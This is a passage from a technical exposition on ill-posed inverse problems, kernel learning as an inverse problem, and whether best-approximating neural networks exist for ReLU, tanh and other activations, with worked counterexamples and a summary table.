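For a fixed matrix, the sensitivity is finite, but it can grow without limit as the number of unknowns grows. Bednarski and Roith illustrate this with numerical differentiation, which recovers the values u₁, …, u_N of a function at N evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 from the running totals f_i = (u₁ + … + u_i)/(N − 1). The solution is u_i = (N − 1)(f_i − f_{i−1}), with f₀ = 0. With N = 1001, raising one measurement by 0.01 raises one recovered value by 10 and lowers the next by 10.

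As N grows, the totals become an integral and the solution becomes the derivative of that integral. An error of 0.01 sin(2πkx) in the integral never exceeds 0.01, but it changes the derivative by up to 0.02πk. This is about 6.3 for k = 100 and grows without bound as k increases. The problem is therefore ill-conditioned for large N and ill-posed in the limit.

Integration is a compact operator. A linear map A between Hilbert spaces is compact if, for every bounded sequence w_n, the sequence Aw_n has a convergent subsequence. In infinite dimensions, such a map cannot have a bounded inverse, meaning one that magnifies lengths by at most some constant C. Any two vectors in an infinite sequence of perpendicular unit vectors e₁, e₂, e₃, … are √2 apart, but some of their images Ae_k are arbitrarily close together, so an inverse would have to stretch arbitrarily small distances to √2.

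A simple compact operator takes an infinite sequence whose squared entries have a finite sum and divides entry k by k. Its singular values are 1, 1/2, 1/3, …. Inverting it multiplies entry k by k, so moving entry 1000 of the data by 0.01 moves entry 1000 of the solution by 10, and later entries are even more sensitive.

Existence fails for the same operator. The sequence y = (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) is valid data, since the squares of its entries add up to π²/6. Solving Aw = y would require w = (1, 1, 1, …), whose squares have no finite sum. Let w_n have n ones followed by zeros. Its loss is the sum of 1/k² over all k > n, which is about 1/n, so the infimum of the loss is 0, but no w attains it. The norm of w_n is √n, so this minimising sequence diverges.

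The two conditions fail together here because they are equivalent when A is one-to-one. Suppose that the inverse of A, defined on the image, magnifies lengths by a factor of at most C. If Aw_n converges to y, then ‖w_n − w_m‖ ≤ C‖Aw_n − Aw_m‖, so the w_n also converge, to some w with Aw = y. The image is therefore closed, and a best solution exists for all data. Conversely, if the image is closed, a theorem of Stefan Banach shows that the inverse is bounded.

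The result also holds when A is not one-to-one, if we choose the minimum-norm solution. Mollenhauer, Mücke and Sullivan (2022), in *Learning linear operators*, note that this solution exists for all data and depends continuously on them if and only if the image of A is closed. The image of a linear map is always closed in finite dimensions, so for a fixed X the minimum-norm solution always exists and is continuous in the data. A compact operator has a closed image only if that image is finite-dimensional.

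### Learning from a finite sample

Poggio and Girosi (1989), in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, compared learning from examples to reconstructing a surface from its heights at scattered points. They called the problem ill-posed because the examples do not determine the surface where there are no data, and added that the data are usually noisy. Making it well-posed requires prior assumptions, and smoothness is one of the weakest. Without any regularity, examples are of no use, as in a telephone directory, where knowing some entries does not help to work out the number for a new name.

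Kernel methods make such an assumption by choosing the function from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. In this kind of function space, each point x has a member K_x whose inner product with any function f in the space is f(x). The kernel K(x, t) is the value of K_x at t. One example is the space of functions on the interval from 0 to π that are 0 at both ends, with ‖f‖² defined as the average of the squared slope f′(x)² over the interval. Its kernel is K(x, t) = min(x, t)·(π − max(x, t)).

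The sampling operator sends a function f to its values (f(x₁), …, f(x_n)) at the training inputs. Finding a function that fits the labels means inverting this operator. In the example, if the inputs are distinct and lie strictly between 0 and π, some function fits any labels. This function is not unique, because adding any bump that is zero at the inputs gives another fit. The minimum-norm solution joins the data points and the two ends of the interval with straight lines.

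This solution is continuous in the labels, but it becomes more sensitive to them as the sample grows. Alternately raising and lowering the labels of 1,000 evenly spaced inputs by 0.01 changes the fitted function by at most 0.01 at any input, but changes its slope by about 6.4 almost everywhere. The function therefore changes by about 6.4 in the norm of the space.

Many other kernels also allow an exact fit. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−|x − t|²), Poggio and Girosi use a 1938 theorem of Isaac Schoenberg to show that, for any labels at distinct inputs, exactly one combination c₁K_{x₁} + … + c_nK_{x_n} fits them. A network with one hidden unit per training example can compute this combination.

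### Learning as an inverse problem

An inverse problem is to recover an unknown f from its effect Af. Researchers had long noticed that learning algorithms resemble methods for ill-posed inverse problems, but had worked out the connection only for finite samples with fixed inputs. De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues (2005), in *Learning from Examples as an Inverse Problem*, extended the connection to examples drawn at random from an unknown probability distribution. The aim in that setting is a low expected risk, the average squared error over the whole distribution.

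Let g(x) be the average label of examples with input x. The expected risk of f is the average of (f(x) − g(x))² plus a constant that measures the noise in the labels. Minimising the risk is therefore a least-squares problem for the equation Af = g, where A is the population operator. This operator maps each function in the kernel space to itself, but we measure the size of the output by the square root of the average of f(x)² instead of the kernel space's norm.

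In the example above, suppose all inputs between 0 and π are equally likely. The function √2 sin(kx)/k has norm 1 in the kernel space because its squared slope averages 1. Its average square is 1/k², so the singular values of A are 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, as in the example with sequences. In general, if the kernel is continuous and the inputs lie in a compact set, the squares of the singular values add up to the average of K(x, x). De Vito and colleagues proved that this sum is finite, which makes A compact.

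They also proved that A is one-to-one if every region of inputs has positive probability. A best function is then unique if it exists, and it exists exactly when the point nearest to g in the closure of the image of A belongs to the image. In the example, suppose every label is 1, so g = 1. No function in the space equals 1 everywhere, because all of them vanish at 0 and π. But a function can rise from 0 to 1 over a short distance h at one end and fall back to 0 over the same distance at the other. Its risk is 2h/(3π) and its squared norm is 2/(πh). With h = 0.01, the risk is about 0.002 and the norm is about 8. As h tends to 0, the risk tends to its infimum, 0, while the norm tends to infinity.

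De Vito and colleagues compared the normal equations for the population and the sample. The population equation is Tf = b, where Tf is the average of f(x)K_x over all inputs and b is the average of g(x)K_x. The sample equation instead averages f(x_i)K_{x_i} and y_iK_{x_i} over the training examples. They showed that, with high probability, the sample equation's operator and right-hand side each differ from their population versions by an amount of order 1/√n.

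This accuracy is not enough to make the solutions close. In the example, a million training points give a bound of about 0.0073 on the difference between the operators, at 95% confidence. The eigenvalues of T are 1/k², which is below 0.0073 for every k ≥ 12. Sampling error could therefore exceed the effect of T on every sine from sin(12x) onwards, and solving the equation would divide by these small eigenvalues. This is why De Vito and colleagues studied regularised least squares, also called ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the norm.

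### Where the analogy is imperfect

In a typical inverse problem, the operator is known. A geophysicist, for example, knows the law that relates a buried body to its gravitational field, and usually has an estimate of the measurement error. In learning, the population operator depends on the unknown distribution of inputs, and the sampling operator is random because the inputs are, so bounding the error requires a probabilistic argument. The sampling operator also produces a list of n numbers, while the population operator produces a function.

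The input distribution also affects how ill-posed the problem is. *Optimal Rates For Regularization Of Statistical Inverse Learning Problems* (2016) points out that the eigenvalues of the population operator depend on it. The same kernel can therefore give an easier or harder problem when the input distribution changes.

Inverse problems also have a stricter measure of success than learning. Solving one means recovering f itself, so the error is the distance to the true solution. Learning requires only low prediction error on new examples. The alternating labels above changed the fitted function by 6.4 in the norm of the space but changed no prediction by more than 0.01. Learning can also succeed when no best function exists. When g = 1, no function in the space has risk 0, but a method succeeds if its risk tends to 0. De Vito and colleagues proved that the risk of ridge regression tends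 to its infimum, whether or not a minimiser exists, if the penalty shrinks slowly enough as the sample grows.

Low prediction error is guaranteed only for inputs like those in training. With the data matrix diag(1, 0.001), an error of 10 in the second weight changes the prediction for the second training example by 0.01, but it changes the prediction for a new example with features (0, 1) by 10.

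The theory also depends on the squared loss, which makes the equation linear. De Vito and colleagues expected other losses to lead to a nonlinear ill-posed problem. Much less theory existed for such problems, and they left this case open.

### Later work on learning and inverse problems

Several later papers study learning from indirect measurements, where the unknown function is f but the labels are noisy values of another function, Bf, at random inputs. *Statistical inverse learning problems with random observations* (2023) shows that, for a linear operator B, this is equivalent to ordinary kernel regression with a different kernel. The equivalence preserves norms, so error bounds for ordinary regression in the norm of its kernel space also apply to recovering f. *Convergence Analysis of Statistical Inverse Problems on Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (2026) treats direct and indirect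 measurements together in Banach spaces, which are complete but need not have an inner product. *Statistical inverse learning and ℓ¹-regularization* (2026) studies nonlinear operators.

Mollenhauer and colleagues studied linear regression in which both the input X and the output Y may have infinitely many components. They sought a bounded linear map θ that minimises the average of ‖Y − θX‖². They showed that the minimisers are exactly the solutions of θC = D, where C is the covariance of X and D is the covariance of Y with X. If a minimiser exists, it is unique exactly when X varies in every direction.

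A minimiser may not exist even when Y is a single number without noise. Let the components X₁, X₂, X₃, … be independent with mean 0 and standard deviations 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, and let Y be their sum. The average squared error of θ = (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, …) is then the sum of (θ_k − 1)²/k². This is the loss from the sequence example, and reaching its infimum of 0 would require every θ_k to equal 1. A minimiser exists if, for some bounded θ, Y equals θX plus noise that averages zero for every value of X.

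When Y has infinitely many components, the operator that sends θ to θC is generally not compact. Suppose C multiplies some direction by μ > 0, and let θ_k send that direction to the k-th of infinitely many perpendicular unit vectors and every direction perpendicular to it to zero. Then the θ_kC are all at least μ apart, so they have no convergent subsequence. The standard theory for compact operators therefore does not apply directly, but Mollenhauer and colleagues proved that this operator has the same spectrum as C, which is compact, and that the usual regularisation methods still work. They concluded that, in terms of regularisation, predicting an infinite-dimensional output from an infinite-dimensional input is "just as hard" as predicting a finite-dimensional one.

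Researchers also use machine learning to solve inverse problems, as Bach, Baptista and colleagues describe in their book *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024). One approach is to learn the forward map, from causes to effects, which is often well-posed and smooth. *Operator learning meets inverse problems* (2025) cautions that training on average error does not ensure a small error in the worst case. During inversion, a cause whose effect the model predicts badly may therefore appear to fit the measurements well.

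## Checking whether a best network exists for a target function

A linear model with finitely many weights always has a best choice of weights because its image, the set of functions it can represent, is a finite-dimensional subspace. If a network's hidden weights are also trained, its image is curved and a best network may not exist. The simplest way to study this is to approximate a known target function on a bounded set of inputs, as if there were unlimited data without noise. A best approximation is a function in the image that is nearest to the target in the chosen distance.

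### What a closed image guarantees

If every target has a best approximation, the image must be closed. Suppose that functions f_n in the image converge to g. The distance from g to the image is then 0, so a best approximation to g must equal g, which puts g in the image. Therefore, any function that networks approach arbitrarily closely but none computes is a target without a best network.

In finite dimensions, a closed image is also sufficient for every target function to have a best network. Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2023) point out in *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?* that this is not true in infinite dimensions. One example of a closed set without a best approximation is the set of functions (1 + 1/n) sin(nx) on the interval from 0 to 2π, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. The set is closed because any two of its members are more than √(2π) apart in L². The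 distance from the n-th function to the zero function is (1 + 1/n)√π. These distances approach √π but never reach it, so no member of the set is closest to the zero function.

An existence proof therefore also needs some compactness, so that a minimising sequence has a convergent subsequence. Restricting the weights to a closed, bounded set is enough. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2020) showed in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that the set of functions the network can produce is then compact for every continuous activation. So if a target has no best network, the weights must grow without limit along every minimising sequence.

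### Limits that no network reaches

A network with two hidden neurons and a smooth activation σ can compute

n(σ(x + 1/n) − σ(x)),

using the output weights n and −n. As n grows, this difference quotient tends to the derivative σ′(x), uniformly on any bounded interval. For tanh, the derivative is 1 − tanh²x and the error is at most 0.39/n, so n = 100 already gives an error below 0.004.

No tanh network with one hidden layer computes 1 − tanh²x, whatever its width. Analytic functions that agree on an interval also agree in the complex plane, so it is enough to compare the network with 1 − tanh²x near the complex point iπ/2. At a small distance d from that point, tanh x has size about 1/d, so 1 − tanh²x has size about 1/d². Each neuron grows at most like 1/d there, and so does any finite sum of neurons.

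The exponential linear unit, which is x for positive x and eˣ − 1 for negative x, allows a simpler argument. Its derivative is continuous, though the derivative's slope drops from 1 to 0 at x = 0. Networks built from this activation are therefore differentiable everywhere, so no such network, however deep, can compute a function with a kink.

Even simple targets can lack a best network. Two neurons and an output bias can compute n²(σ(b + x/n) + σ(b − x/n) − 2σ(b)), which tends to σ″(b)x² as n grows. If σ″(b) is not zero, dividing by it gives x² in the limit. But a tanh network with one hidden layer is bounded on the whole line, and one with the softplus activation, ln(1 + eˣ), grows at most linearly. Since both networks are analytic, neither can equal x² on an interval. Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner (2022), in *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods*, proved that a single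 polynomial target has no best network for softplus, tanh, the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), arctan, the exponential linear unit and softsign, which is x/(1 + |x|). Their result uses the mean squared error on an interval and holds for every hidden layer of at least two neurons.

For ReLU, the difference quotient tends to a step. The function

n·max(0, x) − n·max(0, x − 1/n)

is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1/n and stays there. It differs from the step that is 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for x > 0 only between 0 and 1/n, where the gap is 1 − nx. The squared L² error is the integral of (1 − nx)² over this interval, which is 1/(3n). It tends to 0, but every ReLU network is continuous, so none equals the step. The step therefore has no best approximation in L² among ReLU networks with two or more hidden neurons.

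The ramps do not converge to the step in the uniform distance, because the gap just to the right of 0 is close to 1 for every n. Every continuous function is at least 1/2 away from the step, and the constant function 1/2 is exactly that far away, so the step does have a best approximation in this distance.

With the activation t³, a single neuron is enough to make existence fail. It can compute

((x + b)³ − b³)/(3b²) = x + x²/b + x³/(3b²),

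which tends to x as b grows. On the interval from −1 to 1 the error is at most 1/b + 1/(3b²), or about 0.01 for b = 100. But the neuron can only compute functions of the form a(wx + b)³ + c. Such a function has a nonzero x³ term if a and w are both nonzero, and is constant otherwise, so it never equals x. The choice of distance makes no difference, because all these functions lie in the four-dimensional space of polynomials of degree at most 3.

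With two more cubic neurons, the image is the space of all polynomials of degree at most 3, because the functions (x + b)³ for three different values of b, together with the constants, span that space. The space is finite-dimensional, so every target has a best approximation in it.

### A conjecture and its exceptions

In *Networks and the Best Approximation Property* (1990), Girosi and Poggio asked whether a best neural network exists for a target function. According to Petersen and colleagues, Girosi and Poggio proved that logistic networks with one hidden layer do not have the best approximation property in the uniform distance, and that the set of functions these networks can represent is not closed. They also claimed that the result should hold for every nonlinear activation.

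The Heaviside activation, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, is an exception. In papers from 2000 and 2003, Paul Kainen, Věra Kůrková and Andrew Vogt proved that Heaviside networks with one hidden layer have a best approximation to every target in Lᵖ on the unit cube, for every finite p ≥ 1.

With one input, the proof that a best approximation exists is short. A network with N Heaviside neurons computes a function that is constant except for at most N jumps. Any minimising sequence of such functions has a subsequence along which the positions of the jumps converge. Between two neighbouring limit positions the functions are eventually constant, and these constants stay bounded because the error does. A further subsequence therefore converges to a function with at most N jumps. Pieces whose width shrinks to zero disappear in the limit, which cannot raise the error because their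 contribution to it was never negative. The limit is therefore a best approximation, and a Heaviside network with N neurons can compute it.

Petersen and colleagues found that, for continuous activations, the set of functions a network can represent is almost never closed in Lᵖ. Their theorem covers networks of every depth and all finite p > 0. The activation must be increasing, differentiable outside some bounded interval, and have a nonzero derivative somewhere. It must also either be bounded or have different limiting slopes on the far left and the far right. In the second case, which includes ReLU, the last hidden layer needs at least two neurons. The proof uses networks to approximate a step function, which they cannot represent exactly because it is discontinuous. The inputs can follow any distribution with uncountable support, so the theorem does not apply to a finite training set.

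They proved that the image is also not closed in the uniform distance for eight of the ten common activations they examined, again at every depth, provided the last hidden layer has at least two neurons. For softplus, one neuron is enough. A softplus network can compute ln(1 + eⁿˣ)/n, which differs from ReLU(x) by at most (ln 2)/n, but it cannot equal ReLU because softplus networks are smooth and ReLU has a kink.

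For the two remaining activations, ReLU and its parametric version max(ax, x), Petersen and colleagues proved that the image is closed in the uniform distance if the network has one hidden layer and the inputs fill a cube. This result contradicts the general 1990 claim about closedness.

The reason is that merging ReLU neurons can leave only a jump or a kink. Suppose networks with N neurons converge uniformly. Each neuron has a kink on a hyperplane, which is a point for one input and a line for two. After passing to a subsequence, each hyperplane converges or leaves the set of inputs. When several converge to the same hyperplane, the sum of their neurons could develop a jump across it, as in the step example, but a uniform limit of continuous functions has no jumps. The sum must therefore reduce to at most one neuron plus an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). On a bounded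 set, one neuron can compute any affine function. For example, ReLU(x + B) − B equals x for x ≥ −B. A neuron is always available for this, because a non-constant affine remainder appears only if hyperplanes have merged or left the set.

Whether the set of inputs is bounded matters here. As m grows, ReLU(x + m) − m tends to x uniformly on every bounded interval, but a single ReLU neuron cannot equal x on the whole line. Lindsey (2026) proved in *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces* that the image is closed on the whole input space if we divide the error at x by 1 + |x| before taking the largest value.

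Closedness in the uniform distance does not by itself guarantee that every target has a best approximation. A minimising sequence might behave like the ramps that approach a step, which are bounded but have no uniformly convergent subsequence. Le and colleagues surveyed the results in 2023 and found a proof of closedness for this case, but no proof of the best approximation property.

### Continuous targets and shallow ReLU networks

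In L², the set of functions that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent is not closed, so some targets have no best network. The known examples, such as the step, are discontinuous. Jentzen and Riekert proved in 2022 that every target of bounded slope has a best network when the network has one input and the error is squared. *On the existence of minimizers in shallow residual ReLU neural network optimization* (Dereich, Jentzen and Kassing, 2023) extended this result to any number of inputs and all continuous targets, for networks that add a linear function of the input to the output. *On the existence of optimal shallow feedforward networks with ReLU activation* (Dereich and Kassing, 2023) removed the need for this linear term.

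In its simplest form, their theorem applies to the error ∫|f(x) − N(x)|ᵖh(x)dx with p > 1, where f is the target, N is the network's function and h is the density of the inputs. Both f and h must be continuous, and the set where h is positive must be bounded and convex. A best network then exists for every width.

Both papers first enlarge the image and then show that the added functions are never needed. The added functions, called generalised responses, may jump across hyperplanes. With one input, an example is the function that is 0 for x < 0 and δx + c for x > 0. Two neurons approach it through

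½ ReLU(nx + δx + c) − ½ ReLU(nx − δx − c).

For x > 0, both terms are active once n is large, and their difference is δx + c. For x < 0, both terms are 0 once n is large. A jump therefore counts as two neurons and an ordinary kink as one. A compactness argument like the one for Heaviside networks then shows that the enlarged set contains a best approximation.

It remains to show that a jump is never better than what ordinary networks can do. With one input, we can replace the jump with a steep ramp of width ε centred on it, which also takes two neurons. Suppose that the function minus the target is u just to the left of the jump and v just to the right. If the target and density are continuous, they are almost constant over the width of the ramp. Up to the factor h, the jump then contributes about ε(u² + v²)/2 to the squared error, while the ramp contributes about ε(u² + uv + v²)/3. The difference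 is ε(u − v)²/6, so a narrow enough ramp is always better. For example, if the function jumps from −1 to 1 where the target is 0, a ramp of width 0.1 reduces the contribution from 0.1 to about 0.033.

This calculation also explains the assumptions. For any strictly convex loss, the average over the ramp is less than the average of the two end values, so Dereich and Kassing can allow every p > 1 and many other losses. With p = 1, the two averages are equal whenever u and v have the same sign, so the argument gives no improvement. The density must be positive somewhere along the jump, because otherwise the improvement does not lower the expected loss.

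Their general theorem therefore replaces convexity of the input region with a weaker condition. The inputs must lie in a compact set, and every hyperplane that passes through the interior of the set's convex hull (the smallest convex set containing it) must contain a point where the density is positive.

Without this condition, a best network may not exist, even for a continuous target. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (Martinet and Bungert, 2026) describes inputs from two regions of the plane that are separated by only one line, which touches both. An example is an arch standing on the line, with a hill below whose top touches the line between the arch's feet. Let the target be 1 on the arch and 0 on the hill. Since the regions are a positive distance apart, the target extends to a continuous function on the whole plane. Ramps that rise from 0 to 1 across the line approach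 the target in L² as they get steeper. But a network with one hidden layer could separate the regions only by a kink on that line, and because the network is continuous, it cannot jump from 0 to 1 there. If the density is continuous and positive only inside the two regions, it is zero everywhere on the line, so the condition of Dereich and Kassing excludes this case.

### Two hidden layers

Petersen and colleagues conjectured that ReLU images are closed in the uniform distance at every depth. Le and colleagues found exceptions among sparse networks, in which certain weights must be zero, but these did not settle the conjecture for ordinary networks. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) still listed it as an open problem. Lindsey published a counterexample with two hidden layers in October 2026, and Martinet and Bungert published another in November. Anthropic's AI model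 Claude found Lindsey's counterexample in a search that Lindsey directed, and derived the initial version of Martinet and Bungert's.

Lindsey's network has two inputs, three neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second. The first layer computes u₁ = ReLU(x₁), u₂ = ReLU(x₂) and u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Let

s = u₁ + u₂ − u₃, h₁ = −4u₁ + u₂ + 2u₃, h₂ = −2u₁ + 4u₂.

The whole network computes

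f_M = ReLU(Ms + h₁) − ReLU(Ms + h₂).

If x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, then s = 0 and f_M = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂) for every M. If they have opposite signs, s is the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|. Both ReLUs are active once M is large, so the terms Ms cancel and f_M = h₁ − h₂. At the point (1, −0.5), for example, f_M is 0 for M = 4, −0.5 for M = 5 and −1 from M = 6 onwards. With these h₁ and h₂, the limit L is continuous. The difference between f_M and L at x is at most 4|x|/(M − 2), so the convergence is uniform on every bounded set.

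The function f_M = M(ReLU(s + h₁/M) − ReLU(s + h₂/M)) is again a difference quotient. With one hidden layer, the limit of the difference quotient had a jump, which uniform convergence rules out. Here the limit is continuous and piecewise linear, so we cannot use continuity to show that it is outside the image.

Lindsey's proof instead compares the kinks of L with those that a network of this size can produce. L has kinks along the three lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0, and along two further rays inside the quadrant where both inputs are positive. Suppose that a network of the same size without biases computes L, and that L has a kink at both x and −x. If none of the three first-layer neurons switches on or off at x, each is active near at most one of these two points, so near one of the points at most one neuron is active. The network is then linear near that point and can't have a kink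 there. A first-layer neuron must therefore switch at x, so each of the three lines needs its own neuron, which leaves none for the rays.

Each of the two second-layer neurons must then produce one of the remaining rays. Between the positive x₁-axis and the nearer ray, L is 0, which is possible only if both second-layer neurons are off. Their inputs are strictly negative on the axis, so both neurons stay off just below it. But L equals 2x₂ just below the axis, which is not 0. Biases allow some neurons to act linearly near the origin, and Lindsey excluded these cases by comparing the slopes of L on neighbouring pieces.

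Martinet and Bungert's example has four neurons in the first hidden layer and six in the second, and works for two or more inputs. Two of the first-layer neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − 1 + 2ηx₂) and ReLU(x₁ − 2 + ηx₂) for a small η. Where both are active, the first minus the second is 1 + ηx₂, so the second layer can recover x₂ by subtracting 1 and dividing by η. As η tends to 0, the network's functions converge uniformly, but these two neurons lose their dependence on x₂.

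With two inputs, the limit has twelve points at which a first-layer neuron must switch. Martinet and Bungert placed these points so that four lines can cover all twelve only if every line has the form x₁ = constant. The first layer's output would then not depend on x₂, but the limit does, so no network with four first-layer neurons can compute the limit, however many neurons its second layer has. Adding a fifth first-layer neuron that passes on x₂ is enough to make this possible.

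Uniform convergence on a bounded set implies convergence in L², so the limits in both examples, which are continuous, also have no best network in L². In Lindsey's example, this happens for instance when the inputs are spread evenly over a disc around the origin. The existence theorem of Dereich and Kassing does not extend to two hidden layers. Martinet and Bungert expect closedness to fail with three or more hidden layers too, but they leave that question open, along with the case of two hidden layers and a single input.

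### Fitting slopes as well as values

Sobolev training fits the slopes of the target as well as its values. It minimises a weighted sum of ∫|u − f|ᵖ and ∫|∇u − g|ᵖ, where u is the network's function, ∇u is its gradient, and f and g are the desired values and gradients. Martinet and Bungert proved that a best ReLU network with one hidden layer exists for this objective, for every width and every p strictly between 1 and infinity. The inputs must fill a bounded, connected region with a sufficiently regular boundary, but f does not have to be continuous.

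The gradient term prevents the steep ramps that caused trouble in L². A ramp with slope n and width 1/n contributes nᵖ · (1/n) = nᵖ⁻¹ to the integral of the slope's p-th power, which tends to infinity if p > 1. If p = 1, the contribution is 1 for every n, and existence can fail for losses of this kind. Martinet and Bungert give the example

E(u) = ∫|u| + ∫|u′| + 2|u(1) − u(0) − 1|

on the interval from 0 to 1. The single neuron n·ReLU(x − 1 + 1/n) rises from 0 to 1 just before x = 1 and has E = 1 + 1/(2n). The infimum is 1, but no function attains it. Any nonzero function has E > 1, while the zero function has E = 2.

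Fitting a target's slopes as well as its values, called Sobolev training, does not ensure that a best tanh network exists, because the slopes of the networks' difference quotients converge too. It does not ensure existence for networks with two hidden layers either. In Martinet and Bungert's example, the gradients converge in Lᵖ for every finite p, so the Sobolev training loss for the limit function has infimum 0, but no network with hidden layers of four and six neurons attains it.

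In the table below, "values and slopes" refers to Sobolev training. The negative results for smooth activations apply to networks with at least two neurons in the last hidden layer.

| Activation | Distance | Hidden layers | Does a best network exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviside | Lᵖ, 1 ≤ p < ∞ | one | yes, for every target |
| tanh, logistic, arctan, softsign, softplus, exponential linear unit | Lᵖ or uniform | one or more | not for some targets; with one layer, not even for some polynomials in L² |
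| ReLU | Lᵖ, 1 < p < ∞ | one | not for a step; yes for continuous targets under Dereich and Kassing's conditions |
| ReLU | Lᵖ, 1 < p < ∞ | two | not for some continuous targets, with widths 3 and 2 or 4 and 6 |
| ReLU | uniform | one | image closed, which alone does not prove existence |
| ReLU | uniform | two | not for some targets, with the same widths; closedness open for one input |
| ReLU | uniform | three or more | closedness open |
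| ReLU | values and slopes, 1 < p < ∞ | one | yes, for every target |
| ReLU | values and slopes, 1 < p < ∞ | two | not for some targets, with widths 4 and 6 |

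## Checking whether a best network exists for a finite training set

A training set specifies the target at only finitely many inputs, which removes some of the failures that occur on a whole interval. For example, no ReLU network equals the step that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, but the ramp ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) matches the step's values of 0, 0, 1 and 1 at the training inputs −1, 0, 1 and 2. Lindsey's counterexample with two hidden layers also no longer works on a finite training set. At any given input, the networks f_M in that example equal their limit once M is large enough, so some f_M matches the limit at every training input. Other failures remain, and a finite training set can cause one that does not occur on a cube.

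### Existence and closedness

With n training examples and q outputs, the labels form a list of nq numbers, and so do the network's predictions. The image of the network is the set of all predictions it can produce on the training inputs as its weights vary, so it is a subset of nq-dimensional space. Because this space has finite dimension, a best network exists for every choice of labels exactly when the image is closed.

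Le and colleagues extended this equivalence to other losses. The loss on each example must be continuous and coercive in the prediction, and smallest only when the prediction equals the label. It need not be coercive in the weights, because the compactness argument applies to the predictions. The absolute error meets these conditions, but the cross-entropy loss used in classification does not and can have no minimiser even for a single example.

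The image is certainly closed if the network can fit every label vector. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) shows that ReLU networks of any depth can do this if each hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are distinct inputs. To see why, choose a direction in which the inputs have different coordinates t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ, and let

f(t) = y₁ + c₁ ReLU(t − t₁) + … + cₙ₋₁ ReLU(t − tₙ₋₁).

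We can choose c₁ to fit the second label, then c₂ to fit the third, and so on. This works because each new neuron is zero at the inputs already fitted. Several outputs can share the same neurons, and further hidden layers can pass the neurons' values on unchanged because those values are never negative.

Lim, Michałek and Qi (2021), in *Best k-Layer Neural Network Approximations*, argue that large networks can usually fit their training labels exactly, which is why missing minimisers have not held back deep learning. They also show that smaller networks cannot do this. With p inputs, d hidden ReLU neurons and one output, the image has dimension at most d(p + 1) + 1. For 10 inputs and 100 neurons this bound is 1,101, so with more than 1,101 examples almost every label vector is impossible to fit exactly. Whether a best network exists then depends on the shape of the image.

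### One tanh neuron and three examples

If a and c are nonzero, the predictions of the network c·tanh(ax + b) + d on the inputs 0, 1 and 2 strictly increase or strictly decrease. Otherwise, all three predictions are equal.

Lim and colleagues chose the labels 0, 2 and 1. Among triples that never decrease, the nearest to (0, 2, 1) is (0, 1.5, 1.5), with squared error 0.5. A triple that never increases has an error of at least 2, because its first entry cannot be smaller than its second. The networks

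0.75 + 0.75 tanh(k(2x − 1))

approach (0, 1.5, 1.5) as k grows, and the loss is already about 0.50007 at k = 5. But no network produces this triple, since its entries are neither strictly increasing nor all equal. The infimum is therefore 0.5, and no network attains it.

Small changes to the labels do not remove the problem. Suppose the three labels are different. If the middle one is the highest or the lowest, the closest predictions the network can approach replace it and the other label closer to it in value with their average. Two neighbouring predictions are then equal and the third differs. The network cannot achieve this, so no best network exists. If the middle label lies strictly between the others, the network fits all three exactly, because a suitable choice of a and b gives the two steps between predictions any positive ratio. So if we draw the three labels independently from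 the same continuous distribution, the probability that no best network exists is 2/3.

Lim and colleagues extended the example to larger training sets, more inputs and more layers, always with one neuron per layer. They noted that with wider layers the network can fit any three labels, so a best network always exists for three training examples.

### ReLU networks with one output

A single ReLU neuron, unlike the tanh neuron, has a minimiser for the labels 0, 2 and 1 because it is completely flat on one side. The function 1.5 − 1.5 ReLU(1 − x) takes the values 0, 1.5 and 1.5, so its loss is exactly 0.5.

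Le and colleagues proved that every ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output has a closed image on every finite set of inputs. A best network therefore exists for all labels, even if some weights must be zero. We can prove this in four steps:

1. A hidden neuron contributes a·ReLU(w·x + b) to the output. Since ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) for positive c, we can absorb the size of a into w and b, which leaves only a sign.
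2. Fix the sign of each neuron and the training inputs at which it is active. The remaining weights must satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, such as w·x₁ + b ≥ 0, and the predictions depend linearly on them.
3. A linear map sends a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities to another set of this kind, and all such sets are closed.
4. There are only finitely many choices of signs and active inputs, and a union of finitely many closed sets is closed.

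Requiring some weights to be zero only adds linear equations in the second step. A best network also exists if we limit how many weights may be nonzero without specifying which ones, because there are finitely many ways to place the zeros and we can choose the best network across all the placements.

The same single neuron is a counterexample to a remark by Lim and colleagues that an image of full dimension comes arbitrarily close to every label vector. On the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the image of one ReLU neuron has the full dimension 3. But the neuron's predictions never both rise and fall as the input increases, so they stay at least √0.5, or about 0.71, away from the labels (0, 2, 1).

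### Two outputs and six examples

With several outputs, each hidden neuron has several outgoing weights, and we can no longer absorb them all into w and b. Lim and colleagues found a training set of six examples for which a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs has no minimiser. The networks approaching the infimum have hidden neurons

h₁ = ReLU(−x₁ + (2k + 1)x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + (k − 1)x₂)

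and outputs h₁ − 2h₂ and h₂/k.

| Input | (h₁, h₂) | Prediction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−2, 1/k) | (−2, 0) |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (−4, 2/k) | (−4, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (2k, k) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

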